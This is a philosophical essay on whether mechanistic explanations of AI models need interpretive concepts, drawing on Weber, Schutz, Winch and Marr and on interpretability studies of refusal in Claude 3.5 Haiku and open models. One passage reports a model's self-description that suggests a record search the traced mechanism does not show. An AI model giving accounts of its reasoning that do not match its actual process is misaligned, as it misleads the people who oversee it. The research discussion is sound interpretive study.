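# Interpretive and causal explanation: do mechanistic accounts of AI models need the system's own concepts?

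## Two ways to explain what a system does

An interpretive explanation makes sense of behaviour through the meanings, reasons or rules it has for the agent. A causal explanation identifies what produced an event, so that changing the cause would have changed the event. Philosophers of social science have disputed for more than a century whether causes alone can explain human conduct, or whether an explanation must also use the concepts people use to understand their own actions. The question arises in an unusual form for artificial neural networks, because their developers can read and change every number inside them but still have trouble explaining what the networks do.

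*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a refusal by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. When a user requests an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce the toxic gas chloramine when mixed, the model declines. It will write an advertisement for either substance by itself.

One description of that event doesn't mention gas, cleaning or advertisements. Software cuts the request into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. It turns each token into a list of numbers and puts the lists through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Anthropic trained the model to open its refusals with "I apologize", and on this request "I" gets the highest score. The software adds that token to the text and runs the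 calculation again for the next one. The other description is that the model refused because the mixture would be dangerous.

There is a case for replacing the description in reasons with the description in numbers. The calculation fixes the scores, so a complete account of it leaves nothing for a reason to explain. (Software often picks at random among high-scoring tokens, but that randomness isn't a reason either.) However, a reason also lets us predict other cases. If the model declined because the mixture is dangerous, it should answer a request about bleach alone. The calculation gives the same result, but only after someone thinks to run it on that request, and the numbers don't show which requests belong together. Even two refusals may have no tokens in common if they are worded differently. A defender of the numbers can answer that this is only a matter of human convenience and doesn't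 tell us anything about the model.

One explanation might meet both definitions. The German sociologist Max Weber combined them when he defined sociology as interpreting the meaning of action and thereby explaining its course causally. But according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, many philosophers in the early 1960s believed that reasons could not be causes of anything. On their view, when we say that a man kneels because he has decided to propose, we are not saying that his decision caused him to kneel.

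Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons and Causes" (1963) overturned that consensus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, his argument begins with the fact that people often have many reasons for an action but act on only one. The danger of the gas and the damage to the seller's reputation would each justify declining the advertisement, and Davidson held that only causation can determine which one the refusal was based on. Philosophers who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein still deny that reasons are causes. Queloz, in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, finds the arguments on the two sides equally powerful and thinks both camps could accept that reasons are not causes. Whether a reason is a cause and whether giving a reason is giving a causal explanation are also separate questions, and a philosopher can answer them differently.

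### What researchers can read and change

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers. At each token position the network holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step for layer l roughly as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

where h is the vector, the attention term (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron term (MLP) processes what is already at that position. An activation is a number that a unit of the network computes for a given input, and a layer's activations form a vector. Activations change with every prompt. The weights, the much larger set of numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from one prompt to the next.

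Single activations seldom correspond to anything a person could name, because one unit typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or components in activation space that they treat as single units of meaning. A direction is a fixed proportion among many activations, so a feature can be strong or weak without belonging to any single unit. Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features, and labelled features in their own words after reading the passages of text on which each was active. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns that "feature" sometimes means the internal component and sometimes the thing in the world that the component supposedly stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these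 the vehicle and the content. Showing that a given vehicle has a given content takes further tests.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might collect activations for many prompts, label each prompt as harmful or harmless, and train the classifier to tell them apart. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recount that many badly controlled early probes appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from ones the network had learned.

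Researchers can go further by intervening on a network. They rerun it on the same input, change only selected internal activations, and observe how the output changes. This is mostly impossible with people, so a historian who wants to know whether a different motive would have led to a different act has to argue by comparing cases.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts and their interactions produce its outputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term, ranging from the search for causal mechanisms between input and output to any research on AI interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that a similar end-to-end definition would exclude most early work in the field. The philosopher David Chalmers,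 in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), stresses that these explanations are for theorists, not ordinary users. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), define the work as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Their definition includes translation as well as causal analysis, and the translation needs a source of concepts.

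### Whose concepts?

"The system's own concepts" can mean the system's descriptions of itself, the distinctions its computation depends on, or the concepts of the practice in which its behaviour counts as an action. People easily shift from one meaning to another, but the three can differ widely, as they can when a system refuses a request.

A self-description is what a person or model says about its own reasons, states or methods. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not know. It apologised and said that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure by that name. The wording suggests a search through records, but the mechanism the researchers traced looks different. A group of features that they labelled "can't answer" is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for familiar people and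 topics suppress it. Michael Jordan's name triggers this suppression, but Batkin's does not, so the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

The model did lack the information, so its reply was not exactly false. But a search that fails is a different process from a default that nothing switches off, and self-description raises the question of whether the words match the process. The traced mechanism also has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues had to push features far beyond their natural strength to get these effects, and turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

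An internal category is a distinction that a network encodes in its activations and that its computation depends on, whether or not anyone has a word for it. When the network declines the bleach advertisement, it might be separating harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might only be separating requests that get an apology from those that don't. These two distinctions usually sort requests the same way, so they are hard to tell apart from the network's behavior alone.

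Zhao and colleagues distinguished harmfulness from refusal in three openly available models by examining harmful requests that a model had wrongly accepted and harmless ones that it had wrongly refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these requests mostly lay near those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that chat software appends, they lay near those for requests that had received the same response. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction", and also derived a "refusal direction".

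Zhao and colleagues pushed activations along one direction or the other while the models read harmless instructions, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", followed by a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction moved the models towards answers like "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction still left them at "No". If the harmfulness direction only made a model more likely to decline, it should have produced "No" too. The experiment supports the claim that the models encode two separable distinctions and that their outputs depend on each in a different way. This is a more modest claim than Zhao and colleagues make when they describe what models "internally believe". The name "harmfulness" comes from the datasets used to compute the averages, and the direction could track something that only correlates with harm in those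 datasets.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for particular dangers feed into features for harmful requests in general, which typically respond in conversations between a user and an assistant. These general features then feed into refusals. The researchers suspect that the model learns about the separate dangers from its initial training on text, and that later training as an assistant connects them. If so, the general category of a harmful request is partly a product of the job Anthropic trained the model to do.

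A participants' concept is one that people in a practice must grasp for an act to count as what it is. For example, people must have the concept of a vote for anything they do to count as voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a head movement that could be the same whether a person is indicating agreement or shaking an insect off her ear. Refusing likewise requires a request and a reply that turns it down. Zhao and colleagues mostly counted refusals by searching the output for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method was workable because the people who compiled the phrases already knew what refusing is. In the test about the lights, they counted "No" as a refusal, even though it answered a question about whether a prompt could cause harm and didn't turn down a request.

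The question is whether a refusal took place at all, and who has to understand it as one. Perhaps it is enough that the user does. A ticket inspector can refuse someone entry, whereas a jammed turnstile only keeps people out. Behaviour is also often intentional under one description and not another, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this idea is hard to pin down. For example, the inspector acts intentionally under the description "refusing entry" but not under "making the air vibrate". Part of the dispute is whether experiments on activations could ever show that a language model is like the inspector rather than the turnstile.

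### Marr and the cash register

Separating levels of explanation clears up some of the confusion about what counts as explaining a machine. David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers, set out the standard scheme in *Vision* (1982) and illustrated it with a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level one explains what the register does and why. It adds. The reason it adds and does not multiply lies in the rules that people find appropriate for paying. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not affect the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. In algebra these are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr claims that they define addition. (Strictly they do not: taking the cube root of the sum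 of the cubes passes all four tests as well. But they rule out a great deal.)

The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register adds. It might use decimal numerals, starting from the rightmost digits and carrying when a sum exceeds nine, or it might use binary numerals and a different procedure. The level of hardware covers what physically carries out the procedure. Here that is wires and transistors, but a child with a pencil may be running the same algorithm.

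The levels constrain each other only loosely, and Marr thought many disputes came from answering a question at the wrong level. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb needs a mainly physical explanation. When a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, part of the explanation is presumably a brain circuit with two stable states, but Marr doubted that anyone would be satisfied with an account that left out the two ways of seeing the drawing as a solid cube.

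Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose using Marr's levels to apply the methods of cognitive science to language models. For the bleach advertisement, the computational level would cover which requests the model declines and why declining them is appropriate. Features and their connections belong to the algorithmic level, where most mechanistic interpretability work is done, and the chips belong to the hardware level. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which also sorts the research by Marr's levels, concludes that existing methods at the algorithmic level give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

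Explaining why the cash register does what it does depends on price, purchase and refund, which are participants' concepts, here those of shoppers and cashiers. The register can subtract a refund without understanding what a refund is. An explanation can therefore depend on the concepts of a practice without attributing them to the machine. It is unclear how far this applies to a language model, because the model learned from text by people who make and refuse requests, and it may encode some of their distinctions.

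### Complete arithmetic, incomplete understanding

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation for any prompt and check each step. Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that looking inside a model reveals "vast matrices of billions of numbers", and that nobody can say precisely why it chooses certain words over others. By then researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that every frontier laboratory had a team working out what its own AI was doing, but that the companies still did not fully understand their models.

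Marr pointed out that nobody describes the temperature and pressure of a gas in a bottle by writing an equation for each particle, though the gas consists only of particles. On one view, researchers studying AI models lack an equivalent of temperature, a coarser causal description with fewer parts that still predicts what happens when someone intervenes. That description might not depend on the concepts of the people who talk to the model. On a rival view, no regrouping of the numbers will amount to understanding a refusal until it connects to what a request is and what turning one down involves. The first view seems simpler, but even a coarser causal description needs names for its parts, and in the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, people chose those names by reading text.

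## Weber on understanding an action and explaining its causes

Two of Max Weber's German predecessors separated understanding from causal explanation. The historian Johann Gustav Droysen contrasted the two and made interpretation a separate stage of historical work, after finding the sources and judging their reliability. The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey argued that the human sciences need their own method, *Verstehen* (German for "understanding"), because they study people's inner lives. According to *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity*, Dilthey thought that understanding people means carrying oneself over into their experience through the texts and other traces they left, rather than explaining them causally.

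Weber agreed that we can understand people in a way that we can't understand cells, but he saw this understanding as a means of explaining their actions causally. The opening chapter of his *Economy and Society*, which Talcott Parsons edited in English as part of Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), defines sociology as attempting "interpretive understanding of social action in order thereby to arrive at a causal explanation". Weber also dropped the idea that understanding someone requires reliving their experience. He thought that imagining oneself in Caesar's place is a great help in understanding Caesar, but isn't essential.

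Weber defines action as behaviour to which the person attaches a subjective meaning, including deliberately doing nothing. Action is social when it takes account of what others do. If two cyclists collide, the collision is like a natural event, but their attempts to avoid each other and the insults afterwards are social action. The subjective meaning of an act is the meaning it had for the person, even if that person was confused. Sociologists look for this meaning rather than the correct or valid one that a lawyer or logician looks for.

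### Seeing what someone does and knowing why

Weber distinguished direct understanding from explanatory understanding. An observer who sees a man cutting wood, or reaching for the knob to shut a door, directly understands what he is doing, just as a listener directly understands the statement that two times two is four. Explanatory understanding adds the motive. The woodcutter may be working for a wage, stocking up on fuel for his own house, enjoying the exercise or working off a fit of rage. Someone who writes down 2 × 2 = 4 may be balancing a ledger. In each case the observer explains the act by placing it in the wider course of conduct it belongs to.

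An observer who reports that a man is cutting wood, not that he is scattering chips, has already picked the description under which the man acts intentionally. This is direct understanding, though it is so easy that it hardly seems like understanding.

### Two kinds of adequacy

Weber gives three reasons why a convincing account of someone's motive can still be false. Conscious motives may hide the real ones, even from the agent. Acts that look alike may have different or even opposite motives. And people often have conflicting motives whose relative strength nobody can estimate, so only the outcome gives a solid basis for judging between them. However clear an interpretation is, it remains a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" until someone compares it with the course of events.

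Weber required an interpretation of an action to be adequate in two ways. It is adequate at the level of meaning if, by "our habitual modes of thought and feeling", the action's parts fit together as a typical pattern. It is causally adequate if established generalisations from experience make it probable that events of this kind will happen this way. In his example, the solution to a sum that is correct by current norms of calculation is adequate at the level of meaning. A causally adequate account would give the probability that people get the sum right or wrong, allowing for typical mistakes.

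Weber required both an intelligible meaning and a regularity because either can occur without the other. A regularity with no intelligible meaning remains an incomprehensible statistic, however exact it is. His examples are death rates, fatigue, rainfall and the output of machines, which can matter greatly to a sociologist as conditions of action but are not themselves action. An interpretation may also make perfect sense of something that people hardly ever do, in which case it explains nothing that happened.

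Gresham's law satisfies both requirements. If two coins have the same legal value but one contains more precious metal, people spend the one with less and keep the other. This makes sense for anyone who wants to preserve their wealth, and records confirm that undervalued coins disappear from circulation. Weber remarks that people knew these facts before anyone formulated the law, but that without the interpretation, their wish to understand the cause would have gone unsatisfied.

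Causal adequacy came to Weber from legal theory, as Eberle (2014), in *Methodological Implications of Phenomenological Life-World Analysis*, explains. Johannes von Kries, a physiologist who also wrote on probability, wanted to say when an action counts as the cause of a harm for which a court could punish someone. Suppose a coachman falls asleep, his coach leaves the road, and lightning then kills the passenger. Had the coachman stayed awake, the coach might have been somewhere else and the passenger might have lived. But sleeping coachmen do not in general make death by lightning more likely. In modern notation, with L for death by lightning and S for the coachman's sleep,

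P(L | S) ≈ P(L | not S)

so the sleep is not an adequate cause of the death. If the passenger had died when the coach overturned, the first probability would presumably have been much higher than the second.

Probabilities alone don't establish what caused what. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but holding the needle in place won't prevent one. Weber's definition requires only a probability that one event accompanies or follows another, so it doesn't rule out the barometer as a cause of the storm. (Peter Winch, a philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, later raised a different objection, that a mistaken interpretation calls for a better interpretation and not for statistics.) To find causes, Weber needed a way to work out what would have happened without the supposed cause.

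### Ideal types and the battle of Marathon

One of Weber's tools for explaining actions is the ideal type, a deliberately simplified model of how people would act if they had certain aims and nothing else interfered. The word "ideal" does not imply approval, and the model is not an average. Weber compares it to a physical reaction calculated for an absolute vacuum. To analyse a panic on the stock exchange, one first works out what investors would have done had they stayed calm, then uses fear to explain the difference. A historian of the 1866 war between Prussia and Austria can likewise ask what the two commanders, Moltke and Benedek, would have done with full knowledge of both sides' situations. The historian then looks for misinformation, strategic errors, faulty reasoning, temperament or non-strategic considerations to explain why their actual decisions differed.

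Economic theory consists of ideal types in this sense, since it describes people who want only economic advantage and make no mistakes. Weber thought that a type is more useful the more sharply and unrealistically one draws it. He denied that preferring rational models meant assuming that people are mostly rational, though he admitted that the method can lead researchers to see reason where there is none. Another risk is that when behaviour departs from the model, the historian may have assumed the wrong aim for the commander, and explaining the departure by temperament would then hide the mistake.

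To identify the causes of single events, Weber used a test he called objective possibility. He sets it out in an essay on the historian Eduard Meyer, in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences* (1949). Meyer had argued that the Athenian victory over the Persians at Marathon was decisive for Western culture, and Weber asks what kind of reasoning could support this claim. Observing events more closely would not help, because the claim depends on what would have happened if the Athenians had lost.

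The historian first isolates one factor, the outcome of the battle, and imagines it changed. The historian then draws on two kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of the facts, here that Greece already had mysteries and oracles from which a culture under religious authority could have grown, and that the Persians used national religions to dominate the peoples they ruled, as they did with the Jews. The second, which Weber calls nomological knowledge, consists of general rules about how people tend to react in given circumstances. The historian uses both to judge whether things would probably have gone differently in the respects that matter to the inquiry. If so, the battle was causally important.

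Weber claims only that a different Greek culture would have been the adequate effect of a Persian victory, meaning that the victory would have favoured this result under most of the other conditions one can reasonably imagine. Nobody can show that it must have produced this result. In his dice example, the way a player shakes the box helps to determine each throw, but no rule links a style of shaking to a six. Loading a die does favour one face, whatever else varies, and repeated throws can measure the advantage. Historians usually have no such number, but Weber thinks they can still make rough comparisons of degree.

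The same test can show that a factor hardly mattered. In March 1848 two shots were fired in front of the royal castle in Berlin, and revolution followed. Meyer held that, given the political and social situation, any accident would have set it off. If he was right, the revolution would have happened without the shots, though perhaps later. Weber sums up the method by saying that to reach real causal connections "we construct unreal ones".

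This is a better account of causation than regularity alone, but it depends on rules that historians often don't have. Weber calls the imaginary experiment dangerous and uncertain. The best direct check on Meyer's thesis was how the Persians had behaved after their victories in Jerusalem, Egypt and Asia Minor, and Weber found even that unsatisfactory in some respects. Whether a cause counts as adequate also depends on how the historian groups the conditions. Weber accepts this and says that the difference between adequate and chance causation lies in our abstractions, not in the events. Gaaze (2019) argues that logical weaknesses in von Kries's theory carry over into Weber's models of causation and can lead to at least two kinds of illegitimate judgment.

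Weber regretted that psychological experiments could test interpretations with any accuracy in only a few very special cases. Interventions on a language model provide the causal evidence he lacked, but they don't show whether an interpretation gets the meaning right.

### What the agent may not know

Weber thinks people need the same kind of causal reasoning to explain their own actions. He gives the example of a young mother who slaps her child. When her husband objects, she says that she wouldn't have done it, or not in that way, if she had not just quarrelled with the cook, and that he knows she isn't usually like that. Her excuse is a claim about what would have happened without the quarrel, and she supports it with a generalisation about her own conduct. Meyer's argument about Marathon has the same structure. The mother has more of the evidence than anyone else, since she remembers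 the event from the inside, but Weber regards this as a difference of degree. He adds that when a personality is complicated and hard to interpret, the person concerned often can't supply the decisive information.

In *Economy and Society*, Weber goes further and argues that even honest self-analysis has only "relative value", because repressed motives may be the real driving force. He holds that people mostly act from impulse or habit, with only a vague awareness of what their action means, and are rarely fully conscious of it. He says sociologists may still reason as if people acted on clear intentions, provided they keep track of how far this departs from the facts. Psychologists have since collected experimental evidence that people misreport their reasons.

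For Weber, then, an investigator may overrule the words in which an agent would describe herself. Participants' concepts are harder to discard, and Weber's clearest argument for keeping them concerns the state. A sociologist could in principle replace the ordinary word "state" with newly coined terms for patterns of individual conduct, though this would be extremely pedantic. But people also act on the belief that a state exists and that its laws are valid. This belief has a powerful and often decisive influence on what they do, so an explanation that leaves out their concept of the state omits one of the causes.

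Weber judges whether a pattern is adequate at the level of meaning by *our* habits of thought, and he defines a motive as what seems an adequate ground "to the actor himself or to the observer". Relying on the observer's judgment makes little difference when observer and agent share a culture, but it is a weak point when they don't, because an interpretation might then pass by fitting the observer's concepts alone. Eberle makes the related complaint that appealing to what is habitual brings a statistical standard into a requirement that was supposed to concern meaning.

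Weber also considered explanations below the level of the person, which treat a human being as a collection of cells or divide mental life into elements. He accepted that these can reveal valuable causal regularities. But nobody understands what a cell does in the way they understand what a woodcutter does, and Weber thought that the more precisely natural science defines the elements of mental life, the less we can understand them in that way. He asserts this more than he argues for it. He also allows that future research may discover regularities without meaning beneath conduct that had seemed meaningful. Sociologists would then have to accept those regularities as data, as they accept the need for food, but they would still have to interpret action.

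Machines have no point of view, but Weber held that we can't understand them without reference to the purposes of the people who make and use them. Marr's cash register fits this description well, but a network's activations look more like the cells.

### Schutz's requirement

The Austrian philosopher Alfred Schutz tried to say more exactly how a scientific model should relate to the concepts of the people it describes. In *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences*, Schutz (1954) observes that the world a physicist studies means nothing to the molecules in it, whereas people have already divided up and interpreted the social world before any scientist arrives. People act on these interpretations. The concepts of social science are therefore constructs "of the second degree", which scientists build on the constructs of the people they study.

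In Schutz's account, the scientist builds a model by observing a typical course of action and then imagining an actor, a puppet with only the aims and knowledge that the action requires. The scientist then changes the puppet's circumstances and works out what it would do. An economist, for example, might place the same producer first under open competition and then in a cartel, and compare the firm's output. The model must be logically consistent, and it must satisfy what Schutz calls the postulate of adequacy: if a real person acted as the model indicates, that person and the people around them would have to be able to understand the act in the terms of everyday life.

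An agent can understand an explanation of her action without accepting it. A shopkeeper may deny that she raised her prices because a competitor closed, yet know what it would be to raise them for that reason. The postulate therefore gives the agent's concepts a role in the explanation without making the explanation depend on her agreement. Schutz is less consistent about this than Weber, since he writes in the same paper that, strictly speaking, only the actor knows what he is doing and why.

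The postulate is a weak test of truth. Eberle points to the words "would be" in it, which mean that a model passes if people would understand the act, even if no one ever performs it. A model of calculating buyers who never tire or forget would pass, though no such buyers exist. Schutz had dropped Weber's causal requirement as a separate test because he regarded causal adequacy as a special case of adequacy of meaning. Eberle traces this to the economists around Schutz, who worked with imaginary constructions and little data. One of them, Fritz Machlup, concluded that the basic assumptions of economics need to be understandable but don't need independent empirical verification.

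Eberle proposes asking whether the model captures how the actual people saw their situation, though he admits that no study can fully achieve this. His proposal would repair the part of the method concerned with meaning, but it would not restore attention to the consequences of actions, such as the outcome of Marathon. These consequences were central for von Kries and Weber, and Eberle says Schutz partly lost sight of them. Schutz's postulate can therefore replace at most one of Weber's two requirements for explanation.

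### Is understanding only a source of hypotheses?

Philosophers and sociologists who wanted one scientific method for nature and society had a simpler proposal, which was to use understanding only to suggest explanations. In "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942), Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means deriving it from prior conditions and general laws, in history as in physics. Retz quotes his description of the method of empathy as a "heuristic device" that suggests psychological hypotheses to the historian. Hempel didn't consider the method indispensable, because a historian who can't imagine being a paranoid ruler may still explain the ruler's acts with the help of abnormal psychology. Weber had said something similar about the mad decrees of Tsar Paul of Russia, which he thought pathology could perhaps explain.

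The American sociologist Theodore Abel illustrated the objection in "The Operation Called Verstehen" (1948). On a day when the temperature suddenly fell, he saw his neighbour get up from his desk, chop some wood and light a fire. Abel concluded that the man had felt cold and wanted to get warm. He had linked the weather to the fire through a rule drawn from his own experience, that people who feel cold seek warmth. The rule shows that this link is possible, but only further evidence could show that it held on this occasion, because the neighbour might have wanted to dry his boots. The feeling of having understood him does not add to that evidence.

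This is a serious objection to Dilthey, but Weber had already granted most of it. In his essay on Meyer, he says that great discoveries in mathematics and natural science also begin as flashes of intuition, and that in history too an insight counts as knowledge only once it can pass a causal test. The problem for Weber is that, if understanding only suggests hypotheses, the agent's concepts may be needed only to find the explanation. The finished explanation could then consist of conditions and laws in which those concepts no longer appear.

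The reply is that understanding also determines what there is to explain. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, say that explanation answers the question "why?" and not only "what?". But in social life, even answering "what?" requires understanding what an action means. Schutz imagines a film of a tribal pageant. The camera records every movement, but the same movements might be a war dance, a barter trade or the reception of a friendly ambassador, and the causes to look for depend on which it is. Some actions involve no movement. Refusing to sell goods at a given price is as much an economic act as selling them, but a film would show nothing happening. Abel also relies on what Weber called direct understanding when he reports that his neighbour chopped wood and lit a fire, and only then asks whether his explanation of it is correct.

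A critic can answer that identifying the pageant is one more hypothesis, to be tested by the usual standards. If the visitors leave with some goods and the hosts with others, it was probably barter. Ernest Nagel, whose criticisms Schutz was answering, held that we can learn about human actions from overt behaviour much as we learn the atomic constitution of water from how water behaves. Nagel seems right about the evidence, but we still need the concept of barter, because we have to know what counts as an exchange before the departing goods can be evidence of one. Both the objection and the reply can be correct, since the objection concerns how an interpretation is supported and the reply concerns its content.

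A scientist can use the participants' concepts without believing in them. Schutz mentions the people of Salem in the seventeenth century, for whom witchcraft was part of social reality. A historian can explain a witch trial there only by knowing what those people took a witch to be, but doesn't need to believe that witches existed.

How anyone checks such identifications is less clear. Schutz points to juries, which follow rules of evidence in deciding whether a defendant acted with intent, and to the appeal courts that can review their findings. The philosopher Charles Taylor was more doubtful. He argues in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* that if someone rejects our reading of an expression, we can only offer readings of other expressions, which they may also reject, and that we eventually have to appeal to an understanding both sides share. If that is so, we can use experiments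 to correct an interpretation's causal claims, but an outsider can't learn from experiments alone what the participants were doing.

Schutz conceded that one could imagine a perfected science of behaviour that did without meanings. It might be highly abstract and still predict movements well. But he objected that we would learn nothing from it about the social world as people experience it, so anyone using it to explain a reception for an ambassador would first have to ask people who know what a reception is which movements were part of it.

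## Wittgenstein and Winch on why actions need the agent's concepts

Schutz could imagine a science that predicted people's movements without using their concepts. The British philosopher Peter Winch thought that such a science would not be about actions. In *The Idea of a Social Science and its Relation to Philosophy* (1958), he argued that an investigator who lacks the participants' concepts can't tell when two people have done the same thing, and so has no definite action to explain. He took his main premise from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) discusses at length what it is to follow a rule.

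### The pupil who adds two

Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who has trained a pupil to write number series. On the order "add 2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on, and makes no mistakes in exercises up to 1000. Asked to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way as before. Showing him the earlier numbers again doesn't help, because he and the teacher agree about those.

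Let n be the position of a number in the series. The teacher meant

f(n) = 2n

but the pupil's answers fit

g(n) = 2n for n ≤ 500, and 4n − 1000 for the terms after that.

A rule can depart from the teacher's without a special clause like the one g has for numbers over 1000. For example, h(n) = 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) begins 2, 4, 6 and then jumps to 14. With more factors, such a formula can match the teacher's for as many terms as we like, so any finite run of answers fits infinitely many rules. Even if we choose the simplest, what counts as simple depends on which steps come naturally to us. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally takes "add 2" as we would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000.

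The teacher could add a further instruction, but the pupil might misread that one too. Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, explains that if following a rule always meant applying a formula, each application would need another formula to direct it, in an endless regress. Winch compared this to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts "if p, then q" and also accepts p, but he won't conclude q until Achilles adds the premise that the first two imply q. He then wants another premise, that all three imply q. Anyone who reasons must at some point draw the conclusion without another premise.

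Finding the mechanism that produces the pupil's answers doesn't settle which answers are right. Wittgenstein discusses a machine whose future movements seem to be present already in its construction, and he remarks that we forget its parts may bend, break or melt. The mechanism determines everything the machine will do, including how it will jam. To call the jam a malfunction, we have to know what the machine is supposed to do. (A network's weights likewise fix its output for every prompt without marking any output as a mistake.)

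Wittgenstein answers that a rule has correct and incorrect applications only within a practice. We follow a signpost towards the tip of its arrow because people regularly use signposts that way. He holds that rule-following couldn't have happened just once in history. He also holds that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it, because if the pupil's own opinion made his answers right, he could never get one wrong.

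In a passage that Hertzberg quotes in *The Idea of a Weltanschauung and Its Relation to Philosophy*, Wittgenstein says that people agree in the language they use and in their form of life, meaning the activities and reactions in which their words have a use. They can then say true or false things in that language. He denies that their agreement decides which things are true, so the majority doesn't decide what 1000 plus 2 is. Measurement works in a similar way. If people who measured the same table kept getting wildly different lengths, we wouldn't say that they were measuring it, but agreeing that the table is two metres long doesn't make it that length.

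### Reasons and causes in the *Blue Book*

In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in 1933–34, Wittgenstein distinguishes reasons from causes partly by how people know them. A claim that an action had a certain cause is a hypothesis, which gains support if similar conditions have regularly led to similar actions. Someone who gives her reason for doing something isn't putting forward a hypothesis and doesn't need such observations.

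Wittgenstein gives the example of someone who has painted a red patch on request. If she explains that people once showed her this colour while saying "red", and that it now comes to mind whenever she hears the word, she has given a cause of her choice and not a reason for it. Wittgenstein compares giving a reason to showing a way that leads to the action, which may be the way the person actually went or only a way that accepted rules would allow. Davidson's later objection to Wittgenstein's followers depends on this difference between the way a person actually went and a way the rules would allow.

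Winch drew a similar contrast between a pupil and a dog. The dog has learned to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until its owner gives the word, and the pupil has learned to continue the series of natural numbers past 100. Both behave as they do because of past training, but Winch says the dog has only been conditioned to respond, whereas the pupil knows the right way to go on.

Winch tests whether someone is applying a rule by asking whether it makes sense to distinguish a right way of acting from a wrong one. The person doesn't have to be able to state the rule. But the dog passes this test, because its owner can say when it has eaten the sugar too soon. Winch therefore has to add that the learner must grasp the distinction too, which is much harder to establish from behaviour.

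### Winch's argument

Winch's case for the participants' concepts has three steps.

1. Whether two pieces of behaviour are the same action depends on a rule about which differences matter.
2. When the behaviour is social, this rule belongs to the participants, who, unlike Schutz's molecules, already classify what they do.
3. An investigator's categories must therefore presuppose the participants' categories.

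Winch illustrates the argument with a parable from the Gospel of Luke. A Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men, and a tax collector asks God for mercy. To decide whether they are doing the same kind of thing, one has to consider what prayer is, which Winch says is a religious question. If a sociologist defined prayer as speaking to someone who isn't visibly present, the definition would also include telephone calls.

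Sivadó describes this as a new version of interpretive social science, which shifts the focus from the actor's subjective motives to rule-following and language games, Wittgenstein's term for activities together with the words people use in them. Weber looked for the meaning an act had for the person, but Winch thinks a person can't give an act just any meaning. Winch also uses the example of voting. In a passage that Pettit quotes, he says the voter must understand how what he is doing relates to the government that takes office afterwards. A man who marks a ballot only because everyone else in the queue did hasn't voted in Winch's sense, even if the officials count it.

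### Does every action follow a rule?

The first step applies to physics as much as to religion, since a physicist also needs a rule for what counts as the same kind of particle. Pettit defends it on general grounds. To think of Everest as a mountain, one must be able to recognise the same peak again and to recognise other mountains. One must also be able to get this wrong, because otherwise getting it right would be no achievement.

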